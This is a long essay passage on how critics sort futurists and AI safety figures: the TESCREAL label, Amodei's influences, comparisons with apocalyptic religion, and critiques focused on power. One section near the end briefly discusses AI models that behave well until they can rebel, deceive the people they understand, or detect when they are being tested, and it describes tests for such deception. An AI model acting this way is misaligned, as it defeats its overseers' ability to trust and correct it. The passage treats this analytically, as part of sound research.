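The *New York Times* published a profile of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on 5 November 2026, and Torres discussed it four days later under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". According to Torres's summary of the profile in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Amodei was involved in effective altruism and Rationalism, the work of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky did much to shape his worldview, and he has long worried that the singularity could go wrong.

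The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), gives more of the personal history. As a doctoral student in physics, Amodei found the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded in 2007, and the following year he gave $10,000 through it for medical work in Africa. The two men became friends and housemates, and Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, with whom Amodei founded Anthropic. Amodei was a scientific adviser when the organisation that became Open Philanthropy reported on the risks of AI in 2015. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021.

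These facts undermine the story that Anthropic came from a sudden quarrel with Sam Altman. They also count against the theory that Amodei warns of catastrophe to sell his products, because he was worried well before he had a product. That is probably the most useful thing the lineage shows. Huxiu's essay instead presents the Rationalists as a cult with a white supremacist core. It compares their path from internet forums to investors' money with the way Ariosophy, an occult doctrine of Aryan superiority, reached Heinrich Himmler. The two are alike only in having moved from the fringe to the powerful, as many harmless ideas have also done.

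Torres's own life is the best evidence that people's reading does little to determine their views. Torres read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006. Kurzweil had written in an earlier book that a planet at this stage has "a better than even chance of making it through", and Torres was at first appalled that anyone would take such a risk. The books then persuaded Torres that nothing could stop the technology. Torres embraced the singularity, and ten years later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres now denies that the technology is inevitable and campaigns against it, while Amodei, who also read Kurzweil, founded an AI company.

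Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also disagree, so a person influenced by both has to choose between them. Amodei is building what Yudkowsky wants banned, and he puts the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, traces Amodei's sense of direction to a different influence, the death of his father from an illness that doctors learned to treat much better a few years later. Someone with that history could want faster medical progress without ever having read a book about the singularity.

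Amodei's present words and decisions are better evidence of what he believes today. Weinberg reports some of them in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile that ifeng translated into Chinese. Amodei has had Anthropic's economists model what a singularity would do to American output and unemployment, and one employee said that the singularity is always on his mind. At OpenAI he pushed for reviews of "information hazards", Bostrom's term for knowledge that is dangerous to spread. So the old ideas still influence him. But you could not have predicted from any of this that in September 2026 he would ask the leading laboratories to slow down, or that he would refuse to support a full pause.

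### Who counts as family

Gebru applied the label broadly from the beginning. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in inventing modern AI. When he wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" in May 2023 and cited Bostrom, Gebru said on Twitter that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Bengio had come to the subject through a career in machine learning, not through the Extropians' email list. If citing Bostrom and sharing his worry are enough to place someone in the bundle, then being placed there is not evidence that the person's ideas descend from eugenics.

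Critics have used at least four tests of membership: holding the beliefs, belonging to the communities, funding them, and citing their authors. These tests identify different people, who have different goals.

| Person | Connection to the bundle | What he or they want done about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter | Build faster and resist restraints |
| Buterin | Gave money | Build defences first, and prepare a way to pause |
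| Amodei | Read Kurzweil and Yudkowsky; friends in effective altruism | Slow down without stopping |
| Bengio | Wrote about rogue AI and cited Bostrom | Strong regulation; signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause |
| Yudkowsky | Extropian discussions; founded LessWrong | A worldwide halt |
| Torres | Former longtermist; worked for Kurzweil | A moratorium, perhaps a permanent one |

Nobody could work out the right-hand column from the middle one. Torres would probably reply that the theory is about ultimate goals. Read that way, it predicts that no member of the family will agree to give up superintelligence permanently, however much they argue about timing. Bostrom and Soares fit this prediction, as does Yudkowsky's institute, which wants a temporary halt. The prediction works well for the founders of AI safety, but much less well for people like Bengio, or for the many engineers and officials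 who joined the field recently and have never said what future they want for the galaxy.

Legislators also have to vote on specific policies. Gebru and Torres's recommendation implies a ban on unscoped systems, which would stop much the same training runs as Yudkowsky's halt. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree on policy only after the alignment problem was solved, when Yudkowsky would be willing to build these systems and Torres might not. Andreessen would oppose both the ban and the halt from the start.

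### The word in 2026

Torres believes that the public is coming to accept the TESCREAL argument. In 2023 Torres cited Andreessen's Twitter profile and the appearance of the word "TESCREAL" in the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat*. TIME later described research by Gebru's institute, DAIR, on the ideological roots of AGI alongside its work on the badly paid people who label data for AI companies. In November 2026 Torres reported that the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming extreme, was still moving. Torres cited the profile of Amodei, an article in *The Economist* on 1 October that called effective altruism this century's biggest idea, and homemade magazines in Seattle that explain the TESCREAL worldview.

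Only the magazines clearly show that the theory is spreading. By Torres's own account, the *Economist* journalists came "so close" to connecting the dots but did not connect them, and an article that calls effective altruism the idea of the century is weak evidence that its opponents are succeeding. Torres makes the connection by describing longtermism as just libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, on a utilitarian foundation. The libertarian label is a poor fit for Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to get away from the libertarians, and for Lifland, who wants the American government to stop AI research.

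Torres is now setting up an institute to oppose TESCREAL. As of 9 November, it had no name or website and was looking for funders. Torres hopes it will influence the young progressives who won seats in Congress in that month's midterm elections, and thinks they will listen to a warning about the ideologies behind attempts to build a "Digital God". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute will also ask them to stop the companies making these attempts.

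## Sorting by resemblance to religion

Torres's phrase "Digital God" belongs to another way of classifying futurists, by how closely their beliefs resemble a religion. The critic lists features shared by millennial religions, which expect the present world to end soon and a perfect one to replace it, and then looks for each feature in a movement's writings. The list usually includes a superhuman power, a small group who are saved, and eternal life. Between 2008 and 2013, a scholar of religion, a transhumanist and a declared opponent of transhumanism each made this comparison at length and drew different conclusions.

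### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, gave the method its best-known form. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) names three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

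In those books, the alienation comes from having a body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. The new world is cyberspace, where people will live forever as software after copying, or "uploading", their minds into machines. There is also a resurrection, because Moravec and Kurzweil think a powerful enough computer could simulate the dead, and that the copy would be as good as the original. These minds will then spread through the universe and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.

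In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares the divine plan of the ancient texts with Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. In Kurzweil's account, this law makes the outcome certain without God. Kurzweil himself has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that people need a new religion. Geraci calls the movement an "authentic fake", the historian David Chidester's term for a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious purposes, such as giving people a community and a sense of meaning.

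Geraci uses Japan to show that people can combine robots and religion in different ways. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. These examples are good evidence that religion affects how people welcome robots, but weaker evidence that Christianity produced the forecast of superintelligence, because blessing a robot does not involve making a forecast.

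AI safety fits Geraci's model badly. Moravec believed that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. The field of AI safety exists largely because its researchers think he was wrong.

### Hughes on millennial bias

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, shares many of the hopes he analyses. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) finds the millennial impulse in secular movements too, including revolutionary socialism and fascism. He thinks each type of millennialism has its own biases. Some believers overestimate the risk of catastrophe and others underestimate it, and either may become fatalistic or choose the wrong remedy. Hughes does not dismiss the risks, but wants people to learn about these biases so that they can separate a sound risk assessment from its "psycho-cultural baggage".

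His essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, and he presented the argument in a talk, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, at an Oxford conference on the same subject. The people founding the study of existential risk therefore gave a platform to a warning about the mistakes they were likely to make. Sects rarely invite such warnings, although the invitation does not prove that the founders heeded this one.

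Hughes later applied the idea to the singularitarians. He wrote that most of them thought no war, ban or energy crisis could stop technological progress, much as believers think nothing can stop a prophecy. He also saw the idea of a saved remnant in their beliefs, since many expected that they and other well-connected technologists would be among those who merged with superintelligence. He classed Yudkowsky's institute as "messianic" because it hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from hostile ones.

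Most singularitarians angrily rejected such comparisons. An anonymous editor added a list of replies to Wikipedia: singularitarians relied on evidence, the outcome was uncertain and depended on human action, and insiders would get no privileges. The reply about privileges is true of Yudkowsky, who had required from the start that a singularity be for everyone. Mormon transhumanists saw no insult in the comparison. In 2006 their association published its own list of parallels, matching the singularity to the Millennium and longer lives to the changes Mormons expect when God transfigures the living.

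### Carrico's superlative futurology

Dale Carrico of the University of California, Berkeley, used the same resemblance as an attack. His *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013) separates mainstream futurology from what he calls superlative futurology. Mainstream futurology is the ordinary hype of TED talks, think-tank reports and advertisements for anti-ageing cream, which exaggerate to sell something. Superlative futurists take a real problem and exaggerate it until they are promising to transcend the human condition.

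They make three promises, and Carrico matches each of them to a traditional attribute of God:

- **Superintelligence** starts from practical questions about secure networks and user-friendly software. It corresponds to omniscience.
- **Supercapacitation** starts from medical research and access to health care, and ends in enhancement, uploading and near-immortality. It corresponds to omnipotence.
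- **Superabundance** starts from the general welfare, and ends with nanotechnology or cheap energy producing so much that nobody has to argue about who gets what. It corresponds to perfect benevolence.

Carrico lists Yudkowsky's Friendly AI under superintelligence. On this account, an engineer who fixes a security hole is working on a real problem, but one who tries to make a future superintelligence friendly is not. This distinction was easier to draw in 2013. Companies now give AI models access to their networks and let them write software, so securing a network and controlling an AI have become partly the same job.

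Carrico also argued that superintelligence would not arrive. He wrote that AI's champions had "always only failed" in their predictions, and that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand. This has aged badly, because AI progress over the last decade depended heavily on faster chips, even though they were not sufficient alone.

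Carrico's advice about how to read futurists has lasted better. Transhumanists and singularitarians join organisations, pay dues and follow leaders, so he thinks a critic should treat their papers partly as promotion and signals of loyalty. He points out that the names of Bostrom's successive institutions moved further from "transhumanism" while their concerns stayed much the same. He also warns that what a critic regards as close reading may feel like hate speech to a member of the subculture. Members who feel that way will probably defend their arguments when they should be checking them.

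### The "cult of AI" in 2026

Critics now use religious language more loosely and for a much larger audience. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), an essay published in Tech Policy Press on 17 September, begins with the sale of shares in Musk's SpaceX that June. Part of the pitch to investors was that the industry would soon create AGI or superintelligence, which Maréchal describes as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Believers expect to upload their minds, merge with these beings and eventually succeed *Homo sapiens*. Maréchal thought such ideas too absurd to debate until 2025, but now writes that "the kooks are now in power". Maréchal calls their belief system the "AI cult" and pairs it with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement. In Maréchal's view, the cult ultimately aims to automate away human labour and autonomy and to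 replace democracy with rule by oligarchs.

Maréchal follows Gebru and Torres on who belongs to this belief system, and so includes AI safety. But AI safety researchers are trying to prevent a world in which machines have taken over human decisions. The word "cult" also usually refers to how a group treats its members. In a cult, nobody may contradict the leader, and people who leave are punished or shunned. Musk's wealth and politics may endanger democracy without meeting that description. Some small Rationalist groups have come closer to it, and a White House memo has called effective altruism cultish. But in AI safety as a whole, people often contradict their most famous colleagues in public, as Lifland did the day after Amodei's second essay.

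*Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 18 November 2026) calls technofuturism a religion. The essayist Sam Kahn noticed the resemblance while listening to Musk predict that "Money won't matter in 2036". He first took this as economics, then decided that it was a vision of the end times that also made customers more relaxed about handing over their money now. He compares Musk to a preacher who says that the millennium is coming and asks for tithes. The suspicion is reasonable, but Musk's prediction has a date, which makes it easier to test than most prophecies.

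Kahn's other main example is Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we are living in a computer simulation. Bostrom compared the people running such a simulation to gods and said that an afterlife would be a real possibility, so Kahn has good grounds for calling the paper religious in form. But he is wrong to say that Bostrom thinks the scenario more likely than not. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, nearly all that could run them choose not to, or we almost certainly live in one. The paper also has little to do with AI safety.

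Other writers also use religious language but place people who warn about AI outside the group they criticize. Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) sets "worshippers of machines" against human beings, and treats Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as pulling the fire alarm. The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), an interview with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, groups tech accelerationists with religious fundamentalists and anti-immigrant nationalists as people bringing about the end of the world. Maréchal's sorting by belief puts AI safety among the faithful, but Klein and Taylor sort people by what they are helping to bring about, so the alliance they describe would not include someone who campaigns to stop superintelligence.

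### Prophets of damnation

A critic who sorts by belief can still make a good case that AI safety is the dark half of Kurzweil's religion. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's work to the present and describes the "doomer scenario" as one in which a "quasi-magical entity" outsmarts humanity, gains enormous power and destroys everyone. Kurzweil prophesies salvation by such a being and Yudkowsky prophesies damnation. Going through the features one by one gives a more mixed result:

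| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coming end | God ends the present age | Machines surpass humans | AI may kill everyone or take control |
| A superhuman power | God | Superintelligence, produced by evolution | Superintelligence, probably indifferent to people |
| Who is saved | The righteous | Those who upload their minds | Everyone or no one |
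| Eternal life | In purified bodies | As software | A hope of some founders, not a goal of the field |
| Can people change the outcome? | No, God has decided | Hardly, since progress is inevitable | Yes |

AI safety clearly resembles religion in predicting a coming end and a superhuman power. It has no group of believers who will be saved, because a hostile superintelligence would kill the people who predicted it along with everyone else. The closest thing to a hell in the movement's writings is Roko's basilisk, which some LessWrong members said at the time reminded them of Sunday school. But anyone who took the basilisk seriously would have a motive to help build the AI, whereas Yudkowsky now asks people not to build it.

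The last row of the table matters most. The ancient apocalypses consoled suffering people by telling them that God had already settled the outcome. AI safety is more like the Book of Jonah, in which the prophet tells Nineveh that it will be destroyed in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. A conditional warning like this can move people to act, as Karpf's Cassandras hope to do, but it is harder to test. If governments halt AI development and nothing terrible happens, supporters of the halt will say it worked, and opponents will say there was never any danger.

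### What the resemblance can prove

None of these parallels shows that a forecast is false. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the religious claims deserve public debate whether or not the predictions prove accurate. He went further in a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, writing that the connections between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of what the prophets predict.

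That inference can work, but only to a limited extent. Suppose you give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century, which is odds of one to nine, and then learn that many engineers firmly expect it. If engineers are six times as likely to expect it when it is coming as when it is not, the odds rise to six to nine, or 40%. But if the idea satisfies a religious need, they would expect it almost as readily either way. If the ratio is then only 1.2, your estimate rises to about 12%. The religious explanation removes most of the weight of the engineers' conviction, but it gives you no reason to go below 10%, and it does not affect evidence you can check for yourself.

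Some critics argue instead from the record of past prophets. A post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes a tenth-century bishop who declared Pope John XV to be the Antichrist and Russian Old Believers who said the same of Napoleon. The post attributes such claims to "chronocentrism", the habit of thinking one's own era uniquely important, but adds that if the singularity hypothesis is true, the present era really is that important. The record of failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that the end is near. It is less useful as a statistic, because nobody would be here to count a prediction of human extinction that had come true. The record also depends on which predictions are used for comparison. Beliefs in a coming new world have done very badly, while predictions that machines would take over another human skill have often come true.

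*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the EA Forum, more usefully compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists, and argues that implicit religious narratives led Toby Ord to overemphasise AI relative to climate change. Climate scientists also predict floods and fire, which shows that a frightening apocalyptic story can rest on good evidence. But they can measure warming as it happens and compare it with their models, an advantage that AI safety lacks.

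The resemblance to religion is better at explaining how people come to hold a belief and why they keep it. Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, and Kurzweil's Singularity University received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. A movement that offers a part in the most important event in history will recruit more easily than one that offers a modest improvement in software. Kurzweil also tells doubters that they think in straight lines when history is exponential. That reply can protect the belief from criticism because he could give it to any doubt, including a correct one. Someone in AI safety who attributes every disagreement to wishful thinking is making the same mistake.

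### Forecasts and articles of faith

A forecast differs from an article of faith in that the person holding it will accept evidence that it was wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up, but some concluded that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check it. A forecaster should say in advance what would count against the forecast, and change it if that happens. The test should also be one on which a sceptic would predict a different result. Believers have long cited wars and earthquakes as signs of the end, but sceptics expect them too.

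Some predictions about AI pass this test better than others. Coxon warned that people in the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because he said "could", he will not have been wrong if everyone is alive in 2031. Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 is easier to score. One missed date would not refute someone who gave an event a one in three chance. But if the stated odds were right, five independent forecasts of that kind would all fail only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the time, so a forecaster with that record should admit to having been too confident.

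The older predictions can already be checked against events. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them thought this was at least centuries away. That estimate now looks far too long. Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years had failed by 2023, but he was much closer than the sceptics. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected uploading to become possible at about the time machines overtook people, and nobody is close to uploading a human mind. So the engineering part of their prophecy has held up fairly well, but there has been little progress towards the eternal life they promised, which is the part that most resembles religion.

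*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) compares the AI project to a millenarian one because AI equal to human intelligence "always seems to be in the future". Two years later, forecasters who disagree about almost everything else treat its arrival as a question about the next few years or decades, which weakens this older argument for calling the whole enterprise a faith.

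AI safety researchers have revised their claims as the systems changed. Yudkowsky no longer insists that the great leap in AI capability must come from an AI rewriting itself, and Kokotajlo has admitted his errors about AI's effects on society. An older example of the danger was the paperclip-maker, an AI that took its instructions too literally. Language models usually understand what people mean, so researchers now worry more about a model that understands people and deceives them.

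A critic could call that last change an excuse, like the Millerites' event in heaven. The suspicion is partly unfair, because Bostrom's 2014 book described an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, years before there were well-behaved chatbots to explain. But the idea is dangerous, because if safe and treacherous models both behave well, good behaviour proves very little, and a person could go on fearing treachery whatever the models did.

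Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for evidence that would differ between the two cases. They can put a model in situations where deception would help it achieve its goal and nothing suggests that anyone is watching, or examine its internal workings for plans that it does not reveal. Repeated failures to find deception should lower their estimate of the danger, though less so if the model can detect that it is being tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the greatest need to show that evidence could change its view, because it has changed its programme and its account of how the disaster would happen while becoming more certain that it will. It could answer the charge of religion by saying which results, short of a complete solution to the alignment problem, would make it less certain.

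## Sorting by attention to power and distribution

O'Neil ended her 2017 taxonomy by complaining that a forecast can pass every test and still leave out who will own the machines, who will decide how to use them and who will pay for the damage. Other critics have made this their main criterion, separating people who expect technology to settle questions of power from people who think only politics can.

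### The Californian Ideology

Critics were sorting futurists by their attention to power and distribution before AI safety existed. In *The Californian Ideology*, an essay for the London magazine *Mute*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described a faith spreading from San Francisco and Silicon Valley to the rest of the world. It combined the hippies' attachment to personal freedom with the free-market economics of the New Right. It was held together by technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change whatever people decide. Some believers expected the internet to become an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without fear of censorship. Others expected a perfect market in which anyone could become a successful entrepreneur. Both groups thought technology would bring their utopia unaided, so they never had to argue about which one to build and saw political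 debate as "a waste of breath".

The history of computer funding contradicts the free-market half of the ideology, since the entrepreneurs who wanted less government interference owed the government much of their industry. In the longer version of *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron point out that the British government put £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, into the Difference Engine, an early calculating machine. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the American Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years, and amateurs invented the personal computer.

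Barbrook and Cameron also asked whom the new economy left out. Telephone companies were already neglecting poor inner-city districts, and *Wired* magazine condemned proposals to make the companies serve everyone. They noted that the believers' hero, Thomas Jefferson, wrote about liberty but owned slaves. As an alternative, they pointed to France, where the national telephone company gave away terminals for Minitel, an early online network, and so gained enough users to attract businesses and community groups. The essay mentions the Extropians, whose "post-human" philosophy European artists were copying.

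*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) reports that Silicon Valley's replies to Barbrook and Cameron's essay were mostly hostile. Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired*, called it an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He argued that rich customers who pay high prices for a new device finance the cheap version that everyone else buys later. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the counterculture, denied that technological utopianism had been typical of it. Later research gave Barbrook and Cameron more support. In 2006 the historian Fred Turner traced a network of people from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to self-sufficient living first published in 1968, to the founding of *Wired*.

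Rossetto was largely right about access, since most people in the world now use the internet. But a falling price lets more people use a technology without giving more people ownership of it. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, even though anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed sides since its early days, both by this criterion and by Hughes's division between libertarians and technoprogressives. It now demands that governments stop the AI industry, which no adherent of the Californian Ideology could accept.

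### Up and down

Some futurists agree that technology cuts across left and right, and conclude that politics needs a new axis. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, proposed one in his 1973 manifesto *Up-Wingers*. He regarded the left and the right as equally "down", because both tried to improve life within its natural limits, while Up-Wingers accepted no limit as permanent. In 2014 Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska redefined "up" to mean people who would take risks with new technology, and "down" to mean environmentalists and others who put precaution first. Fuller thinks this division is replacing left and right, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*.

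Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, traces both wings to cybernetics, the study of how complex systems, living or mechanical, process information and survive. Up-wingers took from it the idea that life is information processing, which could continue in machines and expand across the universe. Down-wingers took from it the idea that every living system depends on others, so people should be careful about disturbing them. Zimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, divides the axis into seven positions:

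| Position | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Far Up | Technological transcendence as soon as possible, at whatever human cost | Effective accelerationism |
| Up | Freedom from biological limits on thought and lifespan | Mainstream transhumanism; the Future of Life Institute |
| Centre Up | More human intervention in nature, with selected technologies | The Breakthrough Institute |
| Centre | The joint wellbeing of people, animals and ecosystems | The Planetary Health Alliance |
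| Centre Down | Less human disturbance of nature, with selected technologies | The Berggruen Institute |
| Down | Balance with the Earth, without economic growth | Green parties that favour degrowth |
| Far Down | Almost no human power over nature | The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement |

The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. On Zimmer's compass, the institute is one step from the accelerationists, who reject any pause. That makes sense if the compass measures people's ultimate hopes. But Zimmer applies it only to people who have transferred their loyalty from humanity to life in general, and many AI safety researchers have not. Someone who wants the people now alive to survive and stay in charge of their own affairs does not belong on it.

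Alexander Thomas, who wrote the 2024 book on transhumanism, finds the up/down axis useful and sides with "down". In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, he objects to up-wingers' promise that enough intelligence will end every political dispute, because it excuses them from saying who holds power in the meantime. He calls one result a politics of "exit", in which the rich keep the gains from technology and escape the costs by rocket, bunker or tax avoidance.

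In the earlier book, Thomas had already called it "spurious and simplistic" to treat up against down as the only question at stake. Two transhumanists may want longer lives equally badly but disagree about who should get them first, and an axis that measures only their enthusiasm will put them at the same point. Fuller and Lipinska do not ignore distribution themselves, since they reject the idea that markets have made it redundant. But anyone who used their axis in place of left and right could not show where people stand on distribution.

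Libertarian transhumanists reply that each person should be free to accept or refuse enhancement. Thomas observes that this position also makes individuals responsible for whatever goes wrong and ignores the economic pressures on their choices. An employee whose rivals all take a drug for concentration has a right to refuse it, but may lose the job by refusing.

Thomas's account of "exit" fits some billionaires, but it describes AI safety poorly because a bunker would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. Longtermists are more vulnerable to another criticism, made by both Thomas and Torres, that a war or a genocide can seem like "mere ripples" when compared with trillions of possible future minds.

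### Scoring the executives

Barbrook, Cameron and Thomas chose texts that suited their arguments. Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems. It has four parts, each borrowed from an earlier critic: seeing social problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, believing that technology beats every alternative, and having an almost religious faith in its power.

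Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with the most power over AI, mainly executives of leading AI companies and Nvidia, and partners in the venture capital firms that fund the industry. A search found 32 suitable texts published since 2017, each at least 750 words long. The final corpus has 14 texts, two each by the seven people who had written most: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai of Google, Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

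Pérez-Urbina then coded the texts sentence by sentence. A sentence scores for the doctrine if it expresses one of the four parts, dismisses a worry or proposes a technical remedy. It scores against if it contradicts the doctrine, admits a risk or proposes a remedy that is not mainly technical. The weightier codes count double, and all counts are per 1,000 words. If *P* is the total for the doctrine and *A* the total against it, the two measures are:

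- adherence = *P* − *A*
- balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

Suppose a 2,000-word text says six times that technology drives progress (weight 2) and prioritizes efficiency four times (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If its replies to critics add 2 points and the total against is 5, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and its balance is 5/(10 + 5), or 0.33. An even text would have a balance of 0.5.

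The executives differed a good deal. Andreessen's two texts were extreme and one-sided. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine, and Suleyman's 2024 essay on containing AI scored less strongly against it. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai leaned slightly against the doctrine in a 2020 article asking for regulation, but by 2025 he was strongly for the doctrine. The most extreme scores in both directions came after the launch of ChatGPT.

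Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopia with the claim that technology drives progress. Altman, for example, promised "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree", without saying in that sentence who would distribute it. Pérez-Urbina notes that by writing "shared", Altman answers the worry about inequality before anyone can raise it.

Another finding does not distinguish the doctrine's believers from its critics. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed it or explained it away in the doctrine's favour. These include Amodei's 2023 remarks, the text most opposed to the doctrine. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, admitted no risks. Pérez-Urbina calls the combination of an admitted risk and a technical fix "particularly insidious", but almost anyone who raises a danger goes on to discuss what to do about it.

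The scores also depend on one person's codes and weights, and the paper reports no second coder. Pérez-Urbina offers the scores only as a guide to closer reading. They would split the AI safety field, because proposing a better way to detect deception in a model would add two points toward the doctrine, while proposing a treaty would subtract two. Rebutting a critic also counts toward the doctrine, even when the critic is wrong.

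### Becker and his reviewers

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the same executives and the philosophers and safety researchers whose ideas they use. He regards space colonies, digital immortality and superintelligence as fantasies that hide a desire for power, and he wants to curb the power of the rich. A favourable review from the Center for Genetics and Society, *The Emperors’ New Clothes*, quotes his warning that "concentrated wealth has eroded democracy" and his judgement that the billionaires' visions are "all but impossible".

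Farrell (2025) compares the search for artificial general intelligence with alchemy in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review for the website Lawfare. Renaissance alchemists also promised endless wealth and life, and won the support of monarchs. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money searching for the philosopher's stone.

The most hostile review comes from Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and so belongs to one of the groups Becker attacks. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself, arguing that if superintelligence is impossible, nobody needs regulations to stop companies from building it, just as nobody needs insurance against vampires. Farrell's example of Emperor Rudolf suggests a reply, since Rudolf's subjects paid for the search for the philosopher's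 stone even though it did not exist. A government could sensibly limit the money, electricity and political influence that companies devote to a hopeless project, though it would have no reason to make rules for controlling the superintelligence itself.

Becker's argument about power does not depend on the claim of impossibility and would be stronger without it, because whoever controlled a real superintelligence could have far more power than any billionaire has today.

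Becker also says that humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions". Ćirković replies that Becker defines technology too narrowly, and quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called it "the active human interface with the material world". A tax system might count as a technology by that definition, but calling it one does not help answer Becker's question of whom to tax.

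Becker's grouping leaves out much of Ćirković's own view. Ćirković thinks no good future is possible without research on existential risk, but he dismisses as "unsupported nonsense" the idea that advanced AI must exterminate humanity. He argues that new forms of life seldom eliminate older ones; bacteria, for example, survived the arrival of more complex cells. But humans have wiped out a great many species, so the record is less comforting than he suggests. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the central claim of AI safety, and a critic who asks only whether they challenge the power of the rich will miss that disagreement.

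### "AI safety on whose terms?"

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made a more careful criticism in a July 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?" They observed that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because a system's effects also depend on the institutions, workers and power relations around it. They added that no group of experts should decide alone which risks matter and whose values an AI should follow, and that the public should debate whether to build godlike AI at all.

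Lazar and Nelson's argument applies even if the danger of superintelligence is real. If researchers solve the alignment problem in its narrowest form, so that an AI does exactly what its owner wants, everyone else is at the owner's mercy. Their editorial charges AI safety with distracting people from present harms, counting only some people's harms, serving the companies, and leaving the important decisions to very few people.

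### Does extinction distract people?

BookBrowse, summarising Becker's book, says that fear of a rogue AI comes "at the expense of essential work" on problems such as climate change. Some safety advocates have given critics grounds for this accusation. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but deciding where to put time or money also depends on how likely each harm is and how much the effort would reduce it.

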